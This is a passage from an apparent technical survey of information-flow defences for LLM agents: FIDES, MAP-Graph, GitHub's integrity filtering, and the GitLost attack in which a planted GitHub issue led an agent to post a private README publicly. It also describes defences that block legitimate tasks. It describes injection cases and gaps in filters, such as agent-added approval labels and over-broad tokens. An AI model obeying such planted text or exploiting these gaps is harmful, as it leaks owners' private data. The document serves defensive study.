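The trust and sensitivity tests work on items that already have labels, such as a price list or an email. But most of what an agent sends or saves is new text that its model wrote after reading several items. The policy engine has to work out a label for that text from what the model read.

### Lowest trust, highest sensitivity

Derived content takes the lowest trust and the highest sensitivity of its inputs. If the model writes y after reading x₁, …, xₙ, then

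T(y) = min(T(x₁), …, T(xₙ)) and S(y) = max(S(x₁), …, S(xₙ)).

A single input can corrupt a summary if it is hostile, or turn the summary into a leak if it is secret. When labels are lists of people, Costa and colleagues keep only the readers that all the inputs share, and count everyone who could have written any of the inputs as a possible writer. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text derived from both.

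The rule counts everything in the context as an input, even items that seem to have had no effect on the answer, because it is hard to trace which parts influenced it. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method from other researchers, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and runs the model again on those alone. The new answer can then have a less restrictive label.

In the sales manager's task, suppose the agent reads the anonymous web page W (T = 0.1, S = 0.1) and then the unreleased earnings draft E (T = 0.9, S = 0.9). Its context now has

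T = min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.1 and S = max(0.1, 0.9) = 0.9.

This label is the same as that of M, the unsolicited email with account details, even though the agent has never opened M. If the trust floor and the sensitivity ceiling are both 0.5, anything the model writes next fails both tests.

An engine that checked each item on its own would let the agent quote W to the customer because W is public, and use E to guide its internal work because E is trusted. It would miss the danger that W could contain an instruction to include the draft's margin figures in the comparison. The resulting sentence would look like a remark about a public web page. EchoLeak combined a stranger's email with internal files in the same way.

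### Label creep

A context's label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads, like the session labels proposed for MCP. If 5% of the items an agent reads are untrusted and, independently, 5% are secret, the chance that the context is still trusted after 20 items is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that it is still both trusted and public is about 13%.

This drift towards the least trusted and most sensitive label is called label creep. It affected computers in the late 1960s, under a rule that raised every file a user had open to the highest secrecy level among them. A shared dictionary file became confidential when someone checked a spelling while writing a confidential document, then secret when a colleague used it for a secret report. Once someone used it for a top-secret briefing, only people with the highest clearance could open it.

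As under the military rules of the 1970s, the sales manager's agent can no longer correct the price list after reading W, or write to the customer after reading E, even to confirm a meeting. Costa and colleagues found the same problem in simulated banking tasks, where users often ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the context's trust, so the engine blocks the payment the user wanted. In a task on the chat program Slack, the agent needlessly lowered the context's trust by looking up the list of channels when the user had already named the right one.

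Retries also cause label creep. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent called Randori that writes a short program for each task, runs it and tries again if it fails. An error message can contain outside text, so the next program would inherit the low trust of the failed attempt. Randori therefore tests its programs on an artificial copy of its surroundings, whose responses it can trust, and runs only the finished program on real data.

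CaMeL, a similar defence, gives each attempt a clean label. This is simpler, but Garby and colleagues show that it can leak a secret. Whether the policy blocks an attempt may depend on the secret, so an agent that can retry freely can learn one bit from each attempt until it has the whole secret.

Deleting the context and starting again is a safe way to reset the label, because this also deletes the restricted text, unless the agent carries over a summary of it.

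### How FIDES keeps restricted content out of the context

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is the main published remedy for label creep. It keeps restricted content away from the planning model, the one that chooses the tool calls, and lets that model work with the content indirectly:

1. **Labelling.** The system's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Each tool adds labels to its results, down to single fields if necessary. In an email, for example, the sender's address could be trusted if mail servers have authenticated it, while the body is untrusted.
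2. **Hiding.** FIDES compares each part of a result with the label of the current context. A part that would leave the context's label unchanged goes in as plain text. Any other part goes into a variable, a named storage slot outside the model, and the planning model sees only a name such as `#read_emails_0`.
3. **Passing on.** The planning model can use this name as an argument in a tool call. FIDES replaces the name with the stored text just before the call and keeps the text's own label.
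4. **Inspection.** If the plan depends on what a variable contains, the planning model can put a question to an isolated model and restrict the format of the answer. The answer goes into a new variable. The planning model can then read it, at the price of adding its label to the context.
5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the policy engine checks the label on the choice of tool and the label on each argument. If the call breaks the policy, it does not run. In the researchers' tests, the planning model received a notice and could try another way.
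6. **Labelling the result.** The result of a permitted call combines the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. FIDES then returns to the second step.

Earlier designs of this kind hid every tool result from the planning model. FIDES hides only the parts that would change the context's label, so the model can read as much as possible without losing any permissions.

In the sales manager's task, the price list enters the context as plain text because it is trusted and public. The earnings draft goes into a variable because it is secret, and the web page goes into a separate variable because it is untrusted. The planning model prompts the isolated model to write one sentence comparing the listed prices with those on the web page. The planning model then calls the email tool with the address the manager supplied, the prices and the name of the variable that holds the sentence.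 The decision to send the email and the address are both trusted, and every part of the message is public, so a policy that allows untrusted text in the body permits the call.

The sentence could still be wrong. W cannot redirect the email, but it can mislead the isolated model about the competitor's prices. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. A company can prevent this by requiring trusted content in every argument, but then the agent could not use W at all.

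Hiding content from the planning model works best when the plan doesn't depend on that content. To forward three emails to a colleague, the agent makes the same two calls whatever the emails contain. If the user asks it to create a calendar event only when one of the emails requests a meeting, the planning model has to learn whether one does. FIDES can get a yes or no from the isolated model, let the planning model read it, and then have the isolated model put the date and participants into a fixed form that goes straight to the calendar tool. Because the yes or no comes from untrusted emails, the company's policy has to allow those emails to influence whether an event is created.

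An agent may also act without reading content it should have read. In one banking test, the user asked for a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the subject line of a transaction, so the model judged by the amount and changed the password without inspecting the rest. No untrusted text influenced the decision, but the agent made it on incomplete evidence.

FIDES does not prevent every indirect leak. If the planning model has read the earnings draft, its decision to send a harmless public file could reveal something about the draft. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers content that moves into files and messages, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. They argue that a stricter guarantee would in effect forbid public actions after the agent reads anything secret.

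In the researchers' tests, the policy checks stopped every attack that would have broken a policy. However, the tests hid data based only on trust and did not use the restricted answer formats, so they left part of the design untested.

### Endorsement and declassification

Sometimes the combination rule is stricter than the company wants, and someone has to relax a label. Endorsement raises content's trust label, and declassification lowers its sensitivity label. Each changes one label and leaves the other alone. If t is the new trust and s the new sensitivity, then

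endorsement: (T, S) → (t, S), and declassification: (T, S) → (T, s).

The text derived from W and E has the label (0.1, 0.9). If an authorised person endorses it at 0.9, it becomes (0.9, 0.9), the same as the earnings draft. The agent may use it to guide internal planning but may not send it to the customer. If someone declassifies it to 0.1 instead, it becomes (0.1, 0.1), the same as the web page. The customer may read it, but the agent may not use it to set a discount. With a single trust score, approving the text for one use would also raise its score for the other.

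Garby and colleagues build this separation into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Endorsement is an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every place where a program relaxes a trust label. The researchers give a computer-checked proof that endorsement cannot leak secrets into public outputs, whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies. The one exception is that a secret may still affect whether the program finishes. The proof also covers declassification if the trust and secrecy labels are swapped.

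In one example, an agent sorts an incoming email into a category and uses the category as the subject of its reply. An isolated model picks the category, and its answer is untrusted because it depends on the email. The program matches the answer to a fixed list and endorses the result, which marks it as trusted. An attacker can therefore choose among the listed subjects but cannot write a new one. FIDES policies can make a similar exception for short answers. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run cannot tell whether a value that passed this way was an intended exception or a leak.

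Only someone whom the restricted content cannot influence should be able to relax a label. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) takes two conditions from earlier work on information flow. An attacker who controls only untrusted data must not be able to cause a declassification, and only a party already trusted on the matter may endorse content. The finance director could therefore approve sharing a figure from the earnings draft with the customer, but the agent could not.

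Some tasks can't be done without an endorsement. If a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, an untrusted page has to supply the account number. Randori lets its model write such endorsements into the program before it has seen any outside data, so no hostile page can influence them. But if the friend's page has been hacked, the money still goes to the wrong account.

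Garby and colleagues also ran Randori without endorsements on simulated banking tasks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 attack-free runs with endorsements and 30 without. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsements and 26 without. These gains are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and extend about 20 percentage points either side. No attack on these two models succeeded, with or without endorsements, but the attacks came from a fixed benchmark and could not adapt to the defence.

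### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES comes with version 1.3.0 and later of the core package, according to Microsoft's release announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). It works only in Python so far.

Content is either trusted or untrusted, and its sensitivity is public, private or "user identity", the highest level, for personal data and credentials. Developers label the tools that supply data and set limits on the tools that act. A tool can refuse to run in an untrusted context (`accepts_untrusted`) and can have a maximum sensitivity (`max_allowed_confidentiality`). Microsoft's documentation lists these main settings:

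| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `auto_hide_untrusted` | On | Puts untrusted tool results into variables instead of the context |
| `default_integrity` | Untrusted | Sets the trust of tool results without a label |
| `default_confidentiality` | Public | Sets the sensitivity of tool results without a label |
| `block_on_violation` | On | Stops a tool call that breaks a limit |
| `approval_on_violation` | Off | Asks a person instead of blocking the call |
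| `enable_policy_enforcement` | On | If off, FIDES tracks labels without blocking anything |
| `quarantine_chat_client` | None | Selects the isolated model, which returns only placeholder text until a developer supplies one |

A company can first run FIDES with enforcement turned off to see how many legitimate calls it would block.

Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports in a public GitHub project. An attacker posts a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and publish it in a comment. Automatic hiding is off in the example, so the model reads the instructions, and the context becomes untrusted. The model then follows the instructions and opens the file. FIDES permits this, but the context becomes private. When the agent tries to post the comment, FIDES blocks the call because the comment tool accepts only public content. If the attacker had asked for a change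 to the project's files instead, FIDES would have blocked that call because the file-writing tool can't be used in an untrusted context.

The example code sets only a sensitivity limit on the comment tool. A company that also wants to keep attackers from dictating false public comments should make the tool refuse untrusted contexts.

The released version prevents less label creep than the research design. It compares a tool's limits with the label of the whole context, and it automatically hides only untrusted results. In the sales manager's task, it would hide the web page, but the trusted earnings draft would enter the context and make the whole context private. The released version would then block an email tool limited to public content from sending the customer even the published prices. The research design would hide the draft in a variable too.

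FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public according to the announcement, but as untrusted and public according to the documentation. Microsoft describes the documented setting as secure by default, but this is true only for trust. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads the finance folder, the earnings draft is treated as public under either default, so a sensitivity limit will not block it.

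Microsoft lists four limitations. Developers have to label each data source. A single untrusted item restricts the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly removes it. The approval prompt shows the tool and the label that caused the problem, but not how the label arose. The isolated model can answer only one question at a time and cannot hold a conversation.

To reduce the second problem, Microsoft is considering labeling messages individually and relaxing labels when the software compacts a long context, replacing old messages with a shorter version. Under the combination rule, a summary of an untrusted page is still untrusted, so the software can safely relax the label only if the shorter version no longer depends on the page.

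### MAP-Graph: trust across a record's ancestry

Memory makes label creep last longer. An agent that reads W and saves a note about it must also save the label, as MemLineage does with the trust levels in its records. Otherwise the agent could later treat the note as its own reliable knowledge. But a stored label can carry over into new conversations. An untrusted note lowers the trust of every context that retrieves it, and notes written in those contexts inherit the low trust.

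*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing a memory that several agents share during a task. The system grades trust instead of treating all derived notes alike. For each record, it stores the owner, the permitted readers, and the sources and earlier records the record came from. A record derived from several others gets only the readers they have in common. If they have none in common, only the agent that wrote the new record may read it.

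When an agent searches the memory, MAP-Graph first applies a yes-or-no permission test and removes every record the agent may not read. It ranks the rest by

similarity to the question × path trust

and returns the top five. Path trust is the product of six factors, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Source | The lowest trust among the original sources, or 0.80 if none is on record |
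| Ancestry | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 if any is private and by 0.15 if any is revoked |
| Rewriting | 1 minus a loss of 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for an agent's message and 0.03 for each further transformation, but at least 0.35 |
| Permission | 1 if the agent may read the record, otherwise 0 |
| Verification | 1 plus 0.05 for each high-trust ancestor, up to 1.20 |
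| Writer | 0.95 by default |

A summary of the published price list, with a source trust of 0.9, one high-trust ancestor and a rewriting loss of 0.10, has a path trust of 0.9 × 1 × 0.90 × 1 × 1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81. A summary of the anonymous web page, with no high-trust ancestor, has a path trust of 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.90 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.02.

MAP-Graph multiplies similarity by trust, so a close match cannot make up for low trust the way it did in Aegis. Even a perfect match between the question and the summary of the web page would score only 0.02. An honest but untrusted source would score just as low.

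Before an agent acts, MAP-Graph checks the supporting records again and applies four rules in order:

1. If the action is high-risk and any supporting record has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, block it.
2. If no usable record supports a medium-risk action, ask for the evidence to be verified again. For a high-risk action, ask the user.
3. If a supporting record's ancestry is private, revoked or untrusted, or the agent lacks permission to read it, block the action, redact the content or verify it again, depending on the risk and the cause.
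4. If even the most trusted supporting record falls below the threshold, redact, verify again or ask the user. Otherwise allow the action. The threshold is 0.30 for an answer, 0.85 for a high-risk action and 0.60 for any other action.

These rules keep permission separate from trust, but sensitivity still affects the trust factor. A summary of the earnings draft has the same trusted origin as a summary of the price list, but the penalty for a private ancestor cuts its path trust from 0.81 to 0.36. The private ancestor also triggers the first or third rule. An agent that is allowed to read the draft therefore could not simply use it to plan next quarter's discounts, even though that is what the company wants.

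Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 artificial tasks in corporate work, software engineering and research assistance. The tasks were divided equally among six groups. Two groups contained harmless tasks, and the others tested poisoned memories, private memories, withdrawn permissions and actions of different risk. Four agents, all running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on each task in turn and proposed an action, which the software only simulated. The researchers compared MAP-Graph with seven other memory designs and with versions of itself that lacked one part:

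| Memory design | Task success | Exact decision | Harmless tasks allowed | Unsafe actions | Forbidden reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory without labels | 67.3% | 40.9% | 88.8% | 28.4% | 100% |
| Adapted version of MemLineage | 74.4% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 21.2% | 100% |
| Each record's own labels, ancestry ignored | 74.7% | 46.4% | 88.0% | 20.8% | 43.1% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 90.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
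| MAP-Graph without path trust | 87.4% | 56.4% | 88.8% | 8.6% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the check before actions | 69.4% | 42.6% | 90.0% | 27.0% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the permission test | 96.0% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 0.04% | 100% |

"Task success" is much higher than the share of exact decisions because it counts any safe intervention as correct when the agent should not have acted. Of MAP-Graph's 737 inexact decisions, 601 were safe but different from the prescribed one, 95 needlessly interrupted a legitimate task, and 41 allowed a forbidden action. All 41 were in the group that varied the risk of the action.

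Removing the permission test improved most of the scores, because the agents had more material to work with and the check before actions still stopped nearly all misuse. A company that looked only at completed tasks and unsafe actions would therefore have chosen this version. But without the test, every forbidden read that the agents attempted succeeded, and a later check cannot undo a read.

The benchmark favours MAP-Graph in some respects. Wang and colleagues supplied correct labels for trust, privacy and revocation, the categories the four rules use. They generated the tasks from templates and ran each design once. The tested version of MemLineage lacked the original's signatures and tamper-evident log. On a subset of 540 tasks, MAP-Graph also made the most exact decisions with two other models. With GLM-4-9B, however, its task success was 86.3%, compared with 88.9% for the design that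 ignores ancestry. The software erased the memory after each task, so the results don't show how well labels work over weeks of use.

### When rewriting hides the origin

All these systems depend on knowing where a piece of text came from. When an agent rewrites a web page as a note, the wording may no longer show its origin. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that if the agent failed to record the origin, a later check of the wording cannot recover it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) kept a claim the same and changed only the authority of its source. Across the memory systems and models tested, the stored version often gave the claim more authority than its source had.

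Louck argues that this defeats two common kinds of defence. One judges a memory by its content, and the other relies on a link to the memory's source, which rewriting can break or change. An agent's own summary can make hostile text look harmless, a trusted tool can return text that came from an untrusted page, and several copies of the same false claim can look like independent confirmation.

He proposes recording the origin when the agent writes the memory. Software outside the model labels the memory by channel, and later rewriting cannot raise its trust, so a note based on an untrusted page remains untrusted. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every input to the call was trusted. This applies the combination rule when the memory is written, and the label is stored where the agent cannot change it.

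An untrusted memory can still support an important action if two independent trusted parties confirm the value in question, such as an internal register and a bank confirming an account number. The user can also approve that exact action once. In Louck's tests with eight models, removing the option of confirmation lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77% and did not make any attack succeed. Requiring more than two confirmations would protect better against a compromised source but send more requests to the user.

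Louck checked his argument by computer, examining every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. He then extended the safety result to larger systems with a further argument, made partly by hand. Both assume that the software identifies each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, content from that channel is labeled trusted from the start, and only the requirement for a second independent party limits the damage.

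A system has to enforce source labels as well as record them. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents could still act on notes that stated their source in readable text, so the system also needed a check before each action. Filtering by source also failed when it came after an unsafe summary, because the summary had already lost the source. A low rate of successful attacks doesn't prove that the labels are intact. With one small model, attacks succeeded at a rate of only 0.083, but untrusted content gained undeserved authority at a rate of 0.990.

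When software compacts a long conversation, the summary can also distort the user's own instructions, for example by including a permission the user never gave. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proposes that whatever authorises an action should receive all the user's messages in their original order, and refuse the action if any are missing, repeated or rearranged.

Strict tracking can also lead an agent to reject true information. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory that limits how much low-trust sources can change its beliefs. A false claim got past this limit in every trial when it arrived through a trusted tool, and in none when it was still labeled with its untrusted origin. But the limit also made the memory reject a true correction from a low-trust source, and the agent kept giving the outdated answer.

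## GitHub's agentic workflows as a case of filtering by trust

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026, filters content by trust before an agent reads it. A team writes the agent's instructions in ordinary prose and chooses an event that starts the agent, such as someone opening an issue. The agent then reads the project's discussions and code, and can answer questions, sort bug reports or propose changes. On a public project, almost anyone can open an issue, so a stranger can start the agent and write part of what it reads.

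The agent reads GitHub through a gateway, a program that forwards the agent's tool calls and can alter the replies. According to GitHub's reference documentation, the gateway works out a trust level for each item in a reply and removes any item below the workflow's minimum, which GitHub calls integrity filtering. The gateway logs each removed item with its author and the reason. GitHub's gateway drops an untrusted comment entirely, whereas FIDES would put it into a variable that the agent could still pass on.

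*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group GitHub Next, explains why the group filters content by its author rather than its wording. Attackers can rephrase an instruction or spread it over several fields until a text filter misses it. Maintainers, the people who run a project, can make the filter stricter, but then it also removes more harmless content.

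### Five levels and the rules that change them

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Code changes that a maintainer has accepted into the main version, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items from owners, members and collaborators; changes proposed from within a public project's own repository; every item in a private repository; recognised bots |
| `unapproved` | Items from past contributors and first-time contributors |
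| `none` | Everything else, including items from people with no connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Items from accounts on the team's block list |

A workflow's minimum trust level can be any of the top four levels. The levels reflect both who wrote the content and whether it was reviewed, so once a maintainer merges a stranger's code, that code ranks above the owner's latest comment. Merging thus counts as an endorsement, but a maintainer who checked that the code runs may not have looked for instructions aimed at an agent.

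Maintainers can also attach visible markers to an issue, which GitHub calls labels. A team can choose some of these as approval labels, such as "human-reviewed", and others as refusal labels. To find an item's final level, the gateway starts from the table above and applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the level is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is `none`.
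3. If the author is on the team's list of trusted users, the level is at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is at least `approved`.
5. Otherwise the item keeps its starting level.

A refusal therefore overrides an approval, and a block overrides everything else. A refused item can still reach a workflow whose minimum trust level is `none`, so only a block keeps an item from every agent. Neither the trusted list nor an approval label can raise an item to `merged`.

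An optional feature lets maintainers do the same with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or heart from a trusted member raises an item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to `none`. If maintainers disagree, the disapproval takes precedence.

If the team sets no floor, GitHub applies `approved` in public repositories and no filter at all in private ones.

The filter is weaker for commands that a workflow runs before the agent starts. It applies the floor and the list of permitted repositories to these commands, but not the block list or the labels. If a team blocks a collaborator whose account an attacker has taken over, such a command can still fetch that account's comments, because collaborators start at `approved`. It could then save the comments where the agent will read them.

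### One issue, three workflows

Suppose the sales manager's company keeps the code for its price calculator in a public repository. A customer with no history on the project reports that the calculator rounds discounts wrongly. The company sets a floor of `none` for its spam detector, `unapproved` for the triage agent that sorts new issues, and `approved` for the bug-fixing agent. These floors follow the advice in GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining repositories. All three workflows use the same lists and labels.

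| Event | Level of the issue | Spam detector | Triage agent | Bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer opens the issue | `none` | Reads it | Never sees it | Never sees it |
| A maintainer adds an approval label | `approved` | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| A second maintainer adds a refusal label | `none` | Reads it | Never sees it | Never sees it |
| The company blocks the customer's account | `blocked` | Never sees it | Never sees it | Never sees it |

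The triage agent doesn't see the original report because the floor suggested in GitHub's guide filters out reports from people with no connection to the project. This conflicts with the guide's recommendation to use triage as the entry point for all new issues, "so nothing is silently ignored". Either a maintainer has to notice the report and approve it, or the company has to lower the floor and let strangers' text influence the triage.

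GitHub considers a fairly low trust floor safe for triage because a second control, called safe outputs, limits what the agent can do. The workflow's author lists the permitted actions, such as adding a label or posting a comment, and software outside the model carries out only those. A manipulated triage agent therefore cannot change code unless the author has allowed it to.

A careless choice of labels could undo this protection. GitHub Next uses "triaged" as an approval label in one of its examples, and the maintenance guide lets agents add labels to issues. If a company combined the two, a past contributor could write an issue that persuades the triage agent to label it "triaged". That would raise the issue to `approved`, and the bug-fixing agent would then read it. The gateway checks who added an emoji, but for approval labels it checks only whether the label is present. A company should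 therefore allow only people to add approval labels.

The level also applies to the issue as a whole rather than to one version of its text, so under these rules an issue stays approved even if its author edits it after a maintainer approves it.

### Tags for secrecy and integrity

The five levels rest on a more general model, decentralised information flow control, which GitHub Next outlines in its post. Each agent and each resource (such as a file or an issue) has two sets of tags, one for secrecy and one for integrity. Let Sₐ and Iₐ be the agent's secrecy tags and minimum integrity tags, and Sᵣ and Iᵣ the resource's tags. Then:

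- The agent may read the resource only if Sᵣ ⊆ Sₐ and Iᵣ ⊇ Iₐ.
- The agent may write to the resource only if Sᵣ ⊇ Sₐ and Iᵣ ⊆ Iₐ.

These are the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules with sets in place of levels. Suppose an agent may read the company's private pricing repository, so Sₐ = {pricing}. A public issue has no secrecy tags. The secrecy rule lets the agent read the issue, because the empty set is a subset of every set, but not comment on it, because the empty set doesn't contain the pricing tag. If Iₐ = {approved}, the agent also cannot read a stranger's comment, because the comment lacks that tag.

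In this model the agent has the pricing tag from the start, because the tag represents permission to read the repository. Strict enforcement would therefore stop the agent from commenting in public even if it never opened a private file. FIDES is more lenient because it marks the agent's context as secret only when secret text enters it.

GitHub divides the work between two programs. A guard translates facts about GitHub, such as "a collaborator wrote this", into tags. A reference monitor then compares the sets of tags without using their meanings. To add another source, such as the project-tracking system Jira, programmers write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged.

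The monitor relies on the guard's tags, so a wrong tag can lead to a wrong decision. In release notes of 24 March 2026, GitHub reported fixing a guard that had used the wrong default secrecy label for data from automated runs. The corrected guard bases the label on whether the repository is public or private.

### When a private repository vouches for its contents

The gateway counts every item in a private repository as `approved`, whoever wrote it. It uses the repository's privacy setting, which controls who can read the contents, as evidence of who wrote them.

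A small team whose members write their own comments can reasonably skip checking each author separately. Only people the company has admitted can post in the repository, so the checks would nearly always give the same result.

The rule gives outside text too much trust when an insider or a program brings it in. Suppose the company's support system copies customer emails into issues in a private repository. M, the unsolicited email with account details, would then be marked `approved`, just like a colleague's notes. Error logs can also contain text that a website visitor typed, and employees paste web pages into comments. If the company makes a public project private, strangers' old comments also rise from `none` to `approved`, even though no one has reviewed them.

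GitHub's own tools disagree about such cases. The labelling code for its MCP server treats every issue as untrusted.

The rule also ties trust to sensitivity by giving private items both a secrecy tag and `approved` status. The gateway would therefore give M the same two labels as E, the earnings draft, although the company's policy treats them differently. A maintainer could correct this with a refusal label, but only after noticing the email.

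Workflows in private repositories have another weak default. According to GitHub's documentation on its reading tools, an agent can by default read its own repository and any public one the network firewall allows. With no filter, an agent that looks up a bug in a public project could read strangers' comments alongside private code. A minimum trust level of `approved` would remove most of those comments without hiding the company's own private discussions.

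### From tracking secrecy to enforcing it

In an undated post, GitHub Next says that the gateway labelled and tracked private data but did not yet stop it from reaching unauthorised destinations. Integrity filtering therefore could not prevent leaks between repositories. Other documents suggest that GitHub had added such protections by July 2026.

The gateway already had a policy called "write-sink" for the servers through which agents send output. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*, the gateway's manual, required this policy whenever guards were on, in a version that predates the release of 24 March. The policy lists the secrecy tags that an output server accepts. This resembles a test on release, but the manual derives the list from what the agent may read:

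| Repositories the agent may read | Private data the output server accepts |
|---|---|
| One named repository | Data from that repository |
| All repositories of one owner | Data from that owner's repositories |
| All repositories, or all public ones | Anything |

An output server configured this way accepts anything the agent has permission to read, regardless of who will see the output. This does no harm if the agent can read only public repositories, but if the agent can read everything, it removes the check where a leak would be most serious.

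In March 2026, GitHub promised in *Under the hood* to add controls based on public or private visibility "in the coming months". Version 1.14.0 of its *MCP Gateway Specification*, current in May, had no such controls among the gateway's configuration fields. Version 1.15.0, in place by 12 July, added them.

On that date GitHub merged a code change, *feat* (2026), that lets a workflow's author opt out of two protections against moving private data to public places. One appears to restrict a run to public repositories, and the other accounts for the visibility of the output's destination. An author can exempt particular servers from the second protection or switch off both, although GitHub's compiler does not allow switching off both in strict mode. The July version of the gateway manual also describes two purposes for guard policies, filtering by trust and controlling leaks of private data.

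The protections are therefore on by default from July, at least in the specification. The tests GitHub lists with the change check how the software reads and passes on the settings, not whether the protections stop an actual leak.

### GitLost

Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, published an attack on Agentic Workflows on 6 July 2026. *GitLost*, by its research lead Sasi Levi, describes how his team made an agent reveal the contents of a private repository without needing credentials or access to the organisation.

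The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The workflow started when an automation assigned the issue. The agent followed a request in the issue, fetched a README file (a project's introductory description) from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them. The exposed file came from the researchers' own test project and contained only a few words.

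mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an analysis by a website about MCP, examines the workflow files that Noma made public. They show these settings:

- The agent could read from GitHub but not write to it directly. Its only permitted output was a comment.
- The workflow requested access to its own repository alone, but the researchers had supplied a separate access token that also covered private repositories.
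- The software filled in the trust floor when the workflow started, so the files do not give its value.
- The write-sink policy accepted everything.

GitHub's default minimum trust level for a public repository is `approved`, which should filter out a stranger's issue. The agent read this one anyway, and the published settings allow several explanations. The minimum may have been set lower, or the researchers may have posted from an account that counted as `approved`. The workflow may also have copied the issue directly into the agent's instructions, bypassing the gateway, which filters only what tools return.

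A floor of `approved` that also covered the triggering issue would have stopped a stranger from steering the agent, but it would also have kept the agent from answering questions from the public. A floor of `unapproved` would have let the same text through from anyone whose code the project had once accepted. Because the issue looked ordinary, a maintainer might also have approved it by hand.

A secrecy check would have stopped the leak no matter who wrote the issue. The write rule forbids the transfer because the private file has its repository's tag and the public comment doesn't. As with EchoLeak, either filtering by trust or checking secrecy could have prevented the leak, but with only a secrecy check, an attacker could still have made the agent post a false answer about the public project.

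GitHub's safe outputs did not stop the leak because they mainly control the type and number of actions, and the agent posted a comment, which the workflow's author had allowed. Safe outputs can also remove web addresses and credentials from the text, but a private README may contain neither.

Several developers objected that GitLost was not a flaw in GitHub. The researchers had created a broad token themselves and given it to an agent that answered public issues, against GitHub's advice to grant access only to the repositories an agent needs. By default, GitHub's tools cannot read other private repositories. mcp.directory accepts this but replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some companies probably use one token for everything for convenience. The demonstration cannot show how common this is.

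Restricting the token would have been the simplest remedy. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma recommends this, along with limiting what agents may post publicly and separating users' text from the agent's instructions.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in early July that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, or updated its documentation with Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a security vendor's newsletter, says that GitHub later updated its documentation, but that Noma considers the design flaw still open.

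The code change of 12 July came six days after the disclosure. Its description does not mention GitLost, and the specification already included the protections, so GitHub may have planned them earlier. If the protections work as described, an agent in a public repository could repeat this leak only when the workflow's author has opted out of them.

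## What tests show about leaks prevented and tasks lost

A defence that blocks hostile actions also blocks some legitimate ones, so a useful test has to count both. Researchers use five main measures:

- Attack success is the share of attack runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Leak rate is the share of sensitive items that reach someone not entitled to them. Some studies count the share of runs with at least one leak instead.
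- Tasks completed without attack is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finishes when nobody interferes.
- Tasks completed under attack is the share of attack runs in which the agent still finishes the user's task.
- Requests for approval is the number of times the system stops to ask a person.

The first two can differ, because an agent can obey an attacker without leaking anything, or leak something without an attack.

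Suppose the sales manager's company tries three systems on 100 attacks and 100 ordinary tasks:

| System | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40 | 80 |
| Refuses every tool call | 0 | 0 |
| Checks labels | 2 | 60 |

If attack success is the only measure, a system that refuses everything scores best. Real defences can also score well while preventing useful work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on open-ended tasks in which a detector of injected instructions cut attack success from 37.8% to 0.9%, but the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks with the detector running.

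Hempel and colleagues therefore rank defences by a combined figure:

tasks completed without attack × (1 − attack success).

The three systems in the example score 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, 0 and 0.6 × 0.98 ≈ 0.59. The system that does nothing gets the 0, as it should, but a single score can still rank systems differently from the way a user would. A defence that completes 90% of tasks and lets 20% of attacks through scores 0.72, while one that completes 70% and stops every attack scores 0.70, though a company that handles payroll would probably choose the second.

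Most automated tests don't include a person who can approve blocked actions, so every blocked action stays blocked. In an office, a manager would approve some of those actions, so the tests overstate how many tasks are lost. They also don't count the time people would spend answering approval requests.

### FIDES: what hiding and checking each contribute

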